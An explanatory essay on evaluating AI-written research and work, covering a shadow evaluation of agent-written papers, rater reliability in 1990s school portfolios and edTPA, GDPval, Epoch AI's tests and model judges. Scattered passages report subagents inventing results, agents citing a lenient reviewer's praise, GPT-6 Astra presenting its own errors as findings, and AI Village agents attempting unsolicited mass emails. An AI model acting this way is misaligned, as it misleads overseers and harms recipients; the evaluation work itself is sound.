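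Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for computing hardware and full web access. It could start subagents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and it could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. In pilot runs, agents had settled on an approach too quickly, so the team required each agent to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough.

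The team worked around a bug that kept crashing OpenClaw, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for a clearer rewrite because the first versions were nearly unreadable. All three interventions made it easier for the agents to do well, but the team still rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
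| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected most strongly to the agent's conclusion that the model's internal workings could not be used to detect trouble, because the agent had only tried a few methods and found that they failed. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. Africa also worried that the paper's main measure could make the agent's control over a trait look better than it was, because the agent trained a model on text typical of the trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words.

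The papers had some merits. The agents' surveys of earlier research impressed both authors, who also recognized the agents' first hypotheses as similar to their own early ideas. The agents ran hundreds of hours of experiments on rented processors and solved every technical problem except the OpenClaw bug. One of the personas agent's results also interested Africa. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent trained a model on only the style of such answers, and the wider misbehavior did not appear.

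### Where the research went wrong

The grades show that the papers were bad, but not where the work failed. To find out, the team spent over a hundred hours analyzing the logs, according to their essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). The essay describes five recurring failures.

The agents had poor judgment about what publishable research requires. They tested ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and presented the weak negative results as important findings. They were also uncreative when reviewers found fault with the research design, adding caveats or making a smaller claim instead of redesigning the experiment. Africa noticed that the agent's hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting" as it discarded each one.

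The agents also rarely started over. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had days left to try something else, but spent them on a paper arguing that the task was impossible. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been partly due to their instructions, which required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

The agents also managed time and money poorly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents often checked their remaining budgets, yet they finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions over the days. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review, and one agent never used the paid reviewing tool the team had told it to use.

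The team found no sign that the agents had cheated. If anything, the agents readily dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to check its subagents' work, caught each error before the final draft. These incidents would not have been visible in the grades or the finished papers.

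The logs are better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. Kirgis and colleagues could not agree whether the main problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. A developer would need to know which it was to fix it.

### Forecasts and a second model

Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted how the agents would do. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%, with answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Two rejections are only weak evidence against that estimate, because if each paper had a 30% chance, both would fail about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

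The more specific predictions were more useful. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and seven thought a failure would most likely come from poor creativity and judgment. The logs broadly matched these predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about particular mishaps expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, and seven expected it to report its results selectively, but neither happened. The team had written the predictions down in advance, which prevented anyone from claiming afterwards that they had known the engineering would go well.

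Two-thirds of the forecasters also said that a poor scaffold might explain a failure. To check this, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Given the same budget, the new agent made the opposite mistake from the first, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

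The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was the sole cause, but it was a single run on one question, and the team had spent less time refining the Codex setup. They could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They planned a larger study with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The results they published in August 2026 therefore apply to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since overtaken.

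Newer agents do very well at research when they have a score to improve. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 problems from active scientific research. An agent gets a working solution and up to 12 hours to improve it, and its result is scored against an established expert solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. On average, both passed the expert level within two hours.

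These agents were newer than the ones in the shadow evaluation and had different tasks, so the gap between the two results can't be attributed to the scoring alone. The REE tasks didn't require agents to choose what to pursue or recognize whether the result was good enough, two of the decisions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled worst. Xuan also found that the agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods. An agent could therefore do very well on REE and still struggle to produce the kind of original work expected of NeurIPS papers.

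### What the AI reviewers noticed

The agents in the shadow evaluation had plenty of warning from their own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance over many rounds of revision. Its final reviews contained most of the authors' main objections, including Africa's that the traits were hand-picked and the writing was heavily hedged, and Nguyen's that a few failed attempts did not prove the task impossible.

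But the AI reviewer listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. It was also more lenient than the authors, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers they rejected outright. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was even more lenient and recommended accepting some early drafts. Both agents cited its favorable verdicts in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical.

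Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot show that an AI reviewer can recognize bad research, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To tell the difference, the team would have needed to include good papers too.

AI reviewers can also agree about a paper's strengths and weaknesses but disagree about whether it is good enough. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, review five papers by AI agents, twice each. Both rated correctness well above novelty, generality and clarity, but Gemini's overall scores averaged 5.4 out of 10 and Muse's averaged 4.1. On one paper, Gemini suggested minor revisions, while Muse recommended rejection once and major revision once. An agent that can choose which reviewer to believe, as the agents in the shadow evaluation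 could, can easily overrate its own work.

### Graders with a rival answer

The authors who graded the agents' papers knew that an AI had written them. They had also answered the same questions, so they might have marked down an approach only because it differed from theirs. Africa's review shows that this risk was real. In a side comment marked as unsuitable for a formal review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The remark fairly describes how the two papers differ, but the agent had never seen the original and did not have to share its aims.

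Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that the papers were so clearly poor that bias could not have changed the verdict, and they invite other experts to judge the work. The AI reviews give this some support, since a reviewer that had seen neither of the original papers raised most of the same objections. Some of the faults are also easy to check, such as the broken page limit, or the TabPFN agent's decision to write its own version of an existing method when the original code was public. A rejection is therefore hard to dispute. The exact grades are less certain, and a grader's preference for a rival method would be much more likely to affect the verdict on a borderline paper.

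The graders were also coauthors of the evaluation. Several members of its core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself rapidly into a runaway superintelligence, and the result fits that view. They disclosed this and recruited collaborators with different expectations. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they say they would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators", people who expect the opposite result.

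Evaluators can reduce some of these biases through study design. *Into the Unknown* (2026) also asked scientists to judge AI-written papers that followed up their own work. Each scientist received three papers, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order and without the models' names. Hiding the names prevents a grader from favoring one company's model, but it doesn't prevent a grader from being harsher on AI in general.

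The study also had rubrics that its authors wrote before the scientists saw any of the AI papers. These covered about 97% of the major weaknesses the scientists later identified and 89% of their criticisms of scientific quality and impact. Graders who commit to their criteria in advance have less room to raise their standards when they see an unfamiliar approach. Mixing in human papers on the same question would be a further safeguard, because graders could not be sure which papers were written by AI.

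### Reading and publishing the record

The log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Kapoor and colleagues warn that neither people nor automated tools can be sure of finding everything important in it. The invented phone number shows how easily a detail can be missed, even in a small experiment under daily supervision. Finding no cheating in a log is therefore weaker evidence than finding some. People reading logs may also notice the failures they expect more readily than others, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge about their own analysis.

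A problem discovered late may also have caused harm already. In AI Village, a project that gives several agents open-ended goals, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent monitor the first and flag anything unusual as it happens.

Their other remedy is to publish the logs, so that outsiders can check the analysis and look for things the evaluators missed. The CRUX team released the full logs of the app experiment. The experiment still isn't repeatable, because Apple's reviewers might respond differently next time and future agents could find accounts of the first attempt online.

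Shadow evaluations are harder to publish because they depend on research that is still secret. The personas paper came out after the experiment, but the TabPFN paper was still unpublished when Kirgis and colleagues released their results, so they withheld the corresponding agent-written paper and the agent's detailed logs. They released Nguyen's full review, but outsiders could not yet compare the lower of the two grades with the agent's paper.

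## How far human raters agree on portfolios

Each paper in the shadow evaluation had only one human grader, so nobody knows how closely a second expert's grades would have matched. The school programs of the 1990s are more informative because two people graded many of the portfolios.

### Vermont's first statewide results

In 1992, Vermont had two teachers score each portfolio in a sample. In writing, the student's own teacher gave the first set of scores and a volunteer gave the second. In mathematics, neither rater taught the student. Koretz and colleagues calculated how similarly the two raters ranked the students on each criterion. Averaged over the criteria, the correlation was 0.33 in mathematics in both grades and between 0.34 and 0.43 in writing.

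On the Uniform Test of writing, where every student answered the same prompt, the correlations between raters were 0.75 in fourth grade and 0.67 in eighth. At a correlation of 0.75, one rater's scores predict 56% of the variance in the other's, compared with 11% at 0.33.

Vermont had planned to publish the share of students at each of the four score levels. Rating errors push some scores up and others down, so too many students end up at the extremes. For presentation in fourth-grade mathematics, raters gave 4% of students the top score, but Koretz and colleagues estimated that the true share was about zero. Raters gave 9% the bottom score, compared with an estimated true share of 3%. Koretz and colleagues thought these estimates too risky to publish, but the direction of the error is predictable. When raters disagree this much, an extreme score from one of them is often partly due to chance.

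On average, teachers did not inflate their own students' writing scores. On fourth-grade best pieces, classroom teachers and second raters both averaged 2.8 out of 4, and their averages on each criterion were within 0.1 of each other. Some teachers may still have been generous and others harsh, since those differences would cancel out in an average. Kentucky's teachers had a stronger motive to be generous because their grades could win their schools money.

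### When 89% agreement means little

Percentages of agreement are easier to understand than correlations, but they can make poor grading look good. Chance could have produced most of the 89% agreement on Vermont's eighth-grade mathematics criterion "Outcomes", where the correlation was only 0.35. The first rater gave 92% of students a 1, 7% a 2 and 1% a 3. A second rater who gave out scores in the same proportions without reading any of the work would often have matched the first:

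chance agreement = 0.92² + 0.07² + 0.01² ≈ 0.85

The actual raters therefore did only four percentage points better than chance. A statistic called kappa expresses this as a share of the improvement that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it is 0.04 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.27.

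The same problem distorts comparisons between subjects. Raters agreed exactly on about 60% of mathematics scores and on just under half of the scores for best pieces of writing. But the correlations were no higher in mathematics, where scores often bunched at one or two points on the scale.

Agreement looks even higher when scores one point apart are counted as agreement. *RAND Urges Overhaul in Vt.'s Pioneering Writing Test* (Viadero, 1993) reported that Vermont's education commissioner, Richard Mills, defended the state's writing scores after RAND had again found them unreliable, saying that 90% of disagreements were by only one point. Koretz and colleagues had already refused to count scores one point apart as agreement, because even random ratings on a four-point scale are often that close. For example, two raters who ignore the work and each randomly give 5% ones, 25% twos, 50% threes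 and 20% fours will be within a point of each other 83% of the time.

### Three more years of scoring

Vermont changed its procedures for the second year. Raters did all the scoring for state reports at one site over five days in June 1993, according to *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year* (Koretz, Klein and colleagues, 1993). Twice a day, they practiced on pieces that already had scores and discussed their disagreements.

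The table shows how closely two raters' total scores agreed in each of the first four years, using figures that Stecher compiled. A total score averages a portfolio's scores across all pieces and criteria.

| Portfolio | 1991–92 | 1992–93 | 1993–94 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
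| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The 1991–92 figures are higher than the 0.33 to 0.43 reported earlier because errors partly cancel when many scores are averaged. The Uniform Test of writing also benefits from averaging, and its totals had correlations of 0.87 and 0.82 in the first year. By 1995 the mathematics portfolios had reached about that level, but the writing portfolios were still well below it.

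Averaging probably explains much of why raters agreed more on mathematics portfolios than on writing portfolios. In 1993, when Koretz and colleagues compared raters' scores for one piece on one criterion, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.50 in mathematics and 0.40 and 0.45 in writing. These are close, but a total score was the average of 35 to 49 such judgments in mathematics and only ten in writing.

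Vermont had planned to report a separate score for each criterion, so that a school could see, for instance, that its students solved problems well but explained them badly. Stecher writes that these scores never became reliable enough and that Vermont ended up reporting only totals.

### Raters who agreed with themselves

Raters can disagree because they are tired or careless, or because they have different standards. To find out which mattered more, Koretz and colleagues had raters grade a few portfolios twice, two days apart, without seeing their first scores. If passing conditions such as fatigue had caused the disagreements, raters' second scores would have differed from their first as much as they differed from other raters' scores.

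Raters agreed more closely with their own earlier scores than with other raters' scores. For total scores in fourth-grade writing, the correlation was 0.83 between one rater's first and second scores and 0.56 between different raters. In eighth-grade mathematics, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.79.

A simple model treats each score as the sum of a judgment that all raters share, the rater's own lasting standards, and inconsistency from day to day. Under that model, the fourth-grade writing scores divide up as follows:

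- shared judgment: 56% of the variance
- personal standards: 83% − 56% = 27%
- day-to-day inconsistency: 100% − 83% = 17%

The raters may have looked more consistent than they were because they remembered earlier scores. Some said they recognized the portfolios but did not recall their scores, and they had spent about 16 hours grading in between. Any scores they remembered would make the share attributed to personal standards too high and the share attributed to inconsistency too low.

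When one expert grades an AI agent's paper, the grade can reflect both the expert's inconsistency and their personal standards. Having the same expert grade the paper again would reveal the inconsistency, but only a second expert's grade could reveal the personal standards.

### One impression, many scores

Vermont mathematics raters scored every piece in a student's portfolio on all seven criteria before moving to the next student. This can cause a halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one part of the work influences the scores for the rest. In fourth-grade mathematics in 1992, scores for two pieces on the same criterion correlated at 0.27 on average when one rater scored both, but at 0.13 when different raters did.

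The effect also appeared across criteria. In three of the four groups studied, the scores one rater gave two pieces on different criteria were slightly more alike than the scores different raters gave the two pieces on the same criterion. In those groups, scores depended at least as much on the rater as on the criterion.

Koretz and colleagues suggest that a quality such as neatness might appear throughout a student's portfolio and impress some raters more than others. A rater's view of one piece might also affect their view of the next. A harsh rater, who marks everything down, would produce part of the same pattern. Whatever the cause, up to 49 scores from one rater contain much less information than the same number of independent opinions would.

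Giving each piece to a different rater would remove the carryover between pieces. But Koretz and colleagues estimated that this would only modestly improve the reliability of a student's score on one criterion, partly because students' performance varied so much from piece to piece. It would also make grading much harder to organize.

### Training, rubrics and tasks

The second-year changes seem to have worked in mathematics mainly by making raters more similar in strictness. Differences in strictness accounted for 9% of the variance in fourth-grade mathematics scores and 7% in eighth grade in 1992, but 2% in both grades in 1993. Vermont changed several things at once, so the data cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the practice sessions.

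The writing raters also became somewhat more alike in strictness, but they continued to disagree about which students were better. This disagreement accounted for 18% of the variance in writing scores in both grades in 1992, and for 13% and 16% in 1993, when the mathematics figures had fallen to 5% and 4%. A harsh rater can learn to give higher scores, but that doesn't help when two raters prefer different essays. Daniel Koretz told Viadero that the failure of the same approach in writing pointed to more basic problems in the portfolio's design.

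Some of those problems may have come from the rubrics. The writing rubric defined its score levels partly by frequency. A portfolio earned a 1 for purpose if its compositions "rarely" established a clear purpose and a 4 if they did so "extensively". But many of the detailed descriptions concerned quality, and raters may have reconciled the two differently. They also had no set method for combining several pieces into one score. The mathematics rubric was clearer about how to combine pieces, but raters had to keep 28 score levels in mind, four for each of seven criteria. Koretz and colleagues doubted that every rater could do this or tell all seven criteria apart.

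Raters also agreed more on usage, which covers grammar and mechanics, than on voice. For the part of the writing portfolio outside the best piece, the correlation between raters' scores was 0.57 for usage and 0.37 for voice in eighth grade, and 0.43 and 0.28 in fourth grade. Voice is more a matter of taste than usage, which has conventions that teachers broadly share.

The variety of the work made precise rubrics impossible. When all students take the same test, a rubric can describe a good answer to each question, and raters can practice on real answers. In Vermont, 57 eighth-grade mathematics portfolios from three schools contained about 80 different tasks, only two of which appeared at more than one school. Raters had to apply general criteria to problems they had never seen, and each rater could interpret the criteria differently.

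Agreement on the mathematics totals reached 0.80 and 0.89 by 1995, even though the tasks varied. The variety seems to have made agreement slower to achieve and more dependent on averaging. Koretz and colleagues could only suggest causes in their first report, and no experiment changed the tasks, rubrics and training one at a time.

### Programs with higher agreement

Raters in several other writing programs agreed more than Vermont's did in 1993. The programs' figures are not strictly comparable, because some measure agreement on a total score and others on a single score.

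| Program | Score | Correlation between raters | Main thing standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont, 1993 | Total of ten scores | 0.56–0.63 | Scoring site and practice sessions |
| Kentucky, 1993–94 | Total writing score | 0.67–0.70 | Six types of writing and one overall grade |
| Pittsburgh, 1992 | One of three scores for the whole portfolio | 0.60–0.77 | Raters' shared understanding of good writing |
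| National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) trial, 1992 | Scores by genre and overall | 0.59–0.68 | A separate rubric for each genre |
| Elementary school study, 1993 | One overall score | 0.82 | Similar contents and experienced raters |

Like Vermont, Kentucky specified what kinds of writing a portfolio had to contain, but its teachers considered six aspects of the writing and then gave a single grade. Teachers didn't have to score each aspect separately, but schools learned less about their students' strengths and weaknesses. The correlations cannot show whether Kentucky's grades were too high, because two equally generous raters will agree.

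Pittsburgh is the most surprising case because agreement on a single score was higher than in Vermont, even though Pittsburgh standardized the contents of its portfolios so little. The comparable correlations in Vermont for one criterion in 1993 were 0.46 and 0.52. Pittsburgh students chose pieces under headings such as "a satisfying piece" and "an unsatisfying piece", and included drafts and reflections. Raters could base their scores on any evidence in the folder.

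ASCD's *Portfolio Research* (1994) attributes Pittsburgh's agreement to years of close collaboration. The rubrics came out of a five-year arts education project in which teachers discussed student writing at length. Pittsburgh also had two people rate each portfolio and brought in a third if their scores differed by more than a point. This procedure makes the final scores more dependable, but it doesn't raise the correlation between the first two raters.

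To handle varied tasks, raters in the NAEP trial sorted the pieces by genre and scored them with a six-point rubric written for that genre. Such rubrics are more precise than one rubric for all writing but don't require every student to do the same assignment. The correlations between raters were about the same as those for Vermont's 1993 totals, even though each Vermont total combined ten scores. RAND recommended that Vermont adopt simpler, genre-specific rubrics and narrow its categories, one of which let students submit a poem, a short story or a personal narrative. In mathematics, Vermont had no clear classification of problems on which to base such rubrics.

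The elementary school study, by Herman and colleagues, had the highest agreement and the easiest conditions. The portfolios were mainly stories, and the raters came from a district with long experience grading writing. The raters used essentially the same criteria as in their usual work.

These comparisons suggest that raters agree more when they have a shared understanding of quality or when the work is more alike. They can't show how much each factor contributes, because the programs also differed in size, students and scales. The published results may also be unusually good. ASCD notes that only 13 of 46 portfolio assessments in a national database reported any data on rater agreement.

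Agreement between raters also did not guarantee that scores measured what they appeared to. Stecher reports a correlation of only 0.15 between NAEP's portfolio scores and scores on its ordinary writing test. The two were meant to measure somewhat different things, but Stecher found such a weak relationship unconvincing.

### The dispute over edTPA

Newer evidence comes from edTPA, a portfolio assessment that many American states have used to license teachers. Researchers at Stanford University developed it, and the testing company Pearson runs it. Candidates submit lesson plans, videos of their teaching, examples of students' work and written analysis. A trained scorer usually grades the whole portfolio on 15 rubrics with five levels each.

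For 2014, two scorers independently graded a random sample of 1,808 portfolios. *edTPA Annual Administrative Report* (Nayfeld, Pecheone and colleagues, 2015) reports that they gave exactly the same score 50.1% of the time and were within one point 93.3% of the time. It gives the reliability as 0.86, using kappa n, a version of kappa.

That figure depends on counting scores one point apart as agreement. On a five-point scale, two scorers can produce 25 pairs of scores, of which 13 are within one point and five are identical. Kappa n takes these proportions as the agreement to expect by chance:

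- within one point: (0.933 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.86
- exact agreement: (0.501 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.38

Even 0.38 is probably too high, because the formula assumes that a scorer who guessed would use all five levels equally often, while the real scores clustered around 3. If 54% of scores were threes, 20% each were twos and fours, and 3% each were ones and fives, they would vary about as widely as the real scores did. Chance alone would then produce exact agreement 37% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.20.

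A 2019 study by Drew Gitomer of Rutgers University and colleagues criticized this way of reporting reliability and called for a moratorium on using the scores for important decisions about individuals. Gitomer described edTPA's kappa as "invented", according to Will (2019) in *Researchers*. That is only partly fair, because Nayfeld and colleagues cite a formula published in 1981 for correcting agreement for chance. The stronger objection is to applying the formula to near misses and presenting the result as the reliability of the scores.

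Gitomer gave an example of how one-point differences between scorers can change a result. A candidate who gets a 3 on all 15 rubrics has 45 points, above the recommended pass mark of 42. If a second scorer gives seven 2s and eight 3s, the total is 38 and the candidate fails, yet all 15 pairs of scores still count as agreement. In practice, differences in opposite directions would often cancel out, but not if one scorer was consistently harsher. About one in ten candidates scored between 37 and 41 in 2014, close enough to the pass mark for this to matter.

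Nayfeld and colleagues also report an internal consistency of 0.92, which measures how closely candidates' scores on the 15 rubrics correlate. They interpret it as evidence that the rubrics measure a common quality, readiness to teach. But they used only one scorer's ratings for each candidate, so a halo effect like the one in Vermont would also raise the figure. A better test for a licensing exam would be how often a second scorer changes a pass to a fail or the reverse.

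The developers rejected the criticism. Raymond Pecheone, who directed the Stanford center, told Will that edTPA met technical standards and that a growing body of evidence supported its use. In an article for the education magazine Kappan, Gitomer, José Felipe Martínez and Dan Battey responded that the raw agreement rates were in line with research on similar assessments but the reliability figures calculated from them were not. They also contacted the outside experts named in edTPA's reports as reviewers of its analyses, and a majority replied that they had not known they were listed as members of a review committee.

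The critics were describing their own dispute, and they complained that the developers never submitted a reply to the journal that had published the study. But readers need not trust either side on the statistic itself, because the developers published the exact agreement rates. Two trained scorers gave different scores about half the time, according to those rates.

Reliability can also vary within one kind of assessment. *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings* (2026) examined ratings of teachers by practitioners, rather than researchers, in a middle-income country. The reliability of classroom observations ranged from 0 to 0.75, depending on how raters were assigned and whether the observations took place during training or on the job. High reliability in one group of raters is therefore weak evidence of high reliability in another, even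 when both use the same method.

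## How far people and models agree when they grade AI work

Researchers have begun to publish figures on how closely graders agree about AI work too. Many of these figures are for language models, which developers use as graders because human experts are slow and expensive. A model grader's figure means little without one for human experts doing a similar job.

### Professionals comparing two deliverables

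*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from work people are paid to do. OpenAI chose 44 occupations done mainly on computers, from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, and recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. These professionals turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished document, spreadsheet, slide deck or design. An expert would need about seven hours for the average task and several weeks for the longest.

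Other professionals from the same occupations graded the results on 220 of the tasks. They read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, so each model's score comes from nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all.

The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content of the deliverables. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so a grader who knew these habits could have guessed which deliverable came from a model.

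The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Coin tosses would produce 50% agreement if there were no ties. To get a rough sense of what 71% means, suppose every comparison has a right answer, each expert finds it with probability p, and experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 0.71 implies that p is about 0.82, so a single expert would pick the wrong deliverable nearly one time in five.

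OpenAI also trained a model to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five points below the experts' 71% agreement with each other. Under the same assumptions, though, the automated grader would be right about 75% of the time and make roughly 40% more mistakes than an expert. A machine could also exceed 71% agreement. A grader that was always right would agree with individual experts 82% of the time, since it would differ from them only when they were wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders, and they don't provide automated grades for every task.

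Some comparisons may have no right answer. The newsletter Justified Posteriors treats the experts' disagreement as a sign that taste matters a great deal in this kind of work, and the graders often considered style and layout as well as correctness. If taste explains most of the disagreement, a GDPval score is something like a poll of professional opinion. That is still useful, because clients have tastes too, but the score depends on which experts do the grading.

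In the original standings, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first among seven models, and graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the human expert's. It did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so graders who cared less about appearance might have put GPT-5 first. Appearance was also fairly easy to improve. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, including by looking at its files as images, the black squares that had marred more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

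Newer models have long since overtaken these. Their published GDPval results usually come from the model-graded GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis now lists outside its main index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports more recent results graded by people. It uses the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Graders compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the score is the share they judge at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. With better scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

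GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure how often AI work is at least as good as a professional's. Opus 4.1 came close to half on GDPval, but Fable 5, a much newer model, got less than a sixth on the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks use different projects, and the Remote Labor Index's graders may have been stricter. Even if the graders for each benchmark agreed perfectly with one another, that would not show which score better predicts how AI will do in other jobs.

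### Grading against an employer's standard

Epoch AI's staff tried something similar with their own jobs, but asked whether the AI's work was good enough to use. The idea came from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, which argued for more subjective grading of AI on tasks people regularly do at work.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the study that followed in October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get.

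Epoch AI scored the models' work against the rubric items it would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected the same work from an employee or asked for revisions.

The percentage of rubric items met can also overstate the performance of a model that meets mostly the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report with that mistake might meet many rubric items and still mislead anyone who relied on it.

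The two leading models no longer scored about the same in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

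The choice of tasks makes such results look somewhat worse for the models. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October study because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and removing tasks that models pass tends to raise their failure rate. The grades also reflect one organization's house style. Hong and colleagues contrast a cluttered chart by Fable 5.1 with a simpler one by an Epoch AI designer, but a less demanding employer might have accepted either.

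Hong also found that the models ranked their own output above better human work. An agent working alone has to decide when its work is good enough, so a model with this bias will tend to stop too early. This bias is also a bad sign for anyone who uses models as graders.

### Two committees, one set of papers

In the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures describe the same disagreement. Suppose two committees each accept 25 papers out of 100 and disagree about 25. Each has then accepted 12 or 13 papers that the other rejected, which is about half of the papers it accepted. If both committees had chosen their 25 papers at random, they would have disagreed about 37.5 on average (100 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75), so the real committees disagreed only a third less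 often than they would have by chance.

Agreement on rejections is higher in this example, but not far above chance. Each committee would also reject 83% of the papers the other rejected, while a lottery would reject 75% of them. One committee's decision to accept or reject an AI-written paper is therefore weak evidence unless readers can check the reasons for it, as they can with much of the authors' criticism in the shadow evaluation.

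Kirgis and colleagues also report that about half of the variation in NeurIPS review scores was subjective, so two reviewers' scores should correlate at about 0.5. That is about as low as the correlation for Vermont's fourth-grade writing portfolios in the program's first year. NeurIPS reviewers have far more training in their subject than Vermont's volunteers had in scoring portfolios, but they judge new ideas, and experts can reasonably disagree about which ones matter.

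### How a model judge applies a rubric

A model judge is a language model that grades work. Its instructions usually include a rubric and sometimes a reference answer or another piece of work for comparison. It returns a pass or fail, a score or a preference. Some judges only read a transcript, while others can open files and run programs.

Evaluators can ask a judge for one score on the whole rubric, or have it rule on each criterion separately and combine the results. A RAND report compared several such procedures, using five models and material that included student essays and biology questions. Giving the judge a single rubric reduced the average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than the complicated procedures did. In several cases this judge was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders. That is encouraging for routine grading, but specialist work needs a higher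 standard.

Experts can contribute to automated grading by writing the rubric. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this approach to test whether models can give useful instructions for scientific work. An automated judge scores the long answers by checking whether they contain what the experts' guidance specifies.

The wording of the rubric can make a large difference. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, studied the badges that computing conferences give to the software and data behind research papers. A badge certifies that the material is available, that it works, or that other people can reuse it. The official policy defines the badges but includes no method for checking whether a submission deserves one, so Wu and colleagues wrote a rubric for this. Reviewers have to run the software, because results the developers saved earlier don't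 count as evidence that it works. Reviewers also record every repair they make, so that the software doesn't get credit for problems they fixed.

Wu and colleagues tested AI agents on 60 submissions and compared the agents' badges with those people had settled on. Three coding agents matched people's badges more often with the detailed rubric than with the official policy, by 11 to 28 percentage points. An agent designed to work through the rubric in a fixed order did best, matching 70.6% of the badges.

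Human reviewers also had trouble grading consistently. Two of the researchers had independently graded 24 other submissions using a draft of the rubric. They agreed on 74.2% of 120 individual judgments but on only 54.2% of the final badges, because a badge depends on several judgments and a single difference can change it. The draft was unclear on some points, such as whether software had to reproduce all of a paper's results to count as working or only a representative part.

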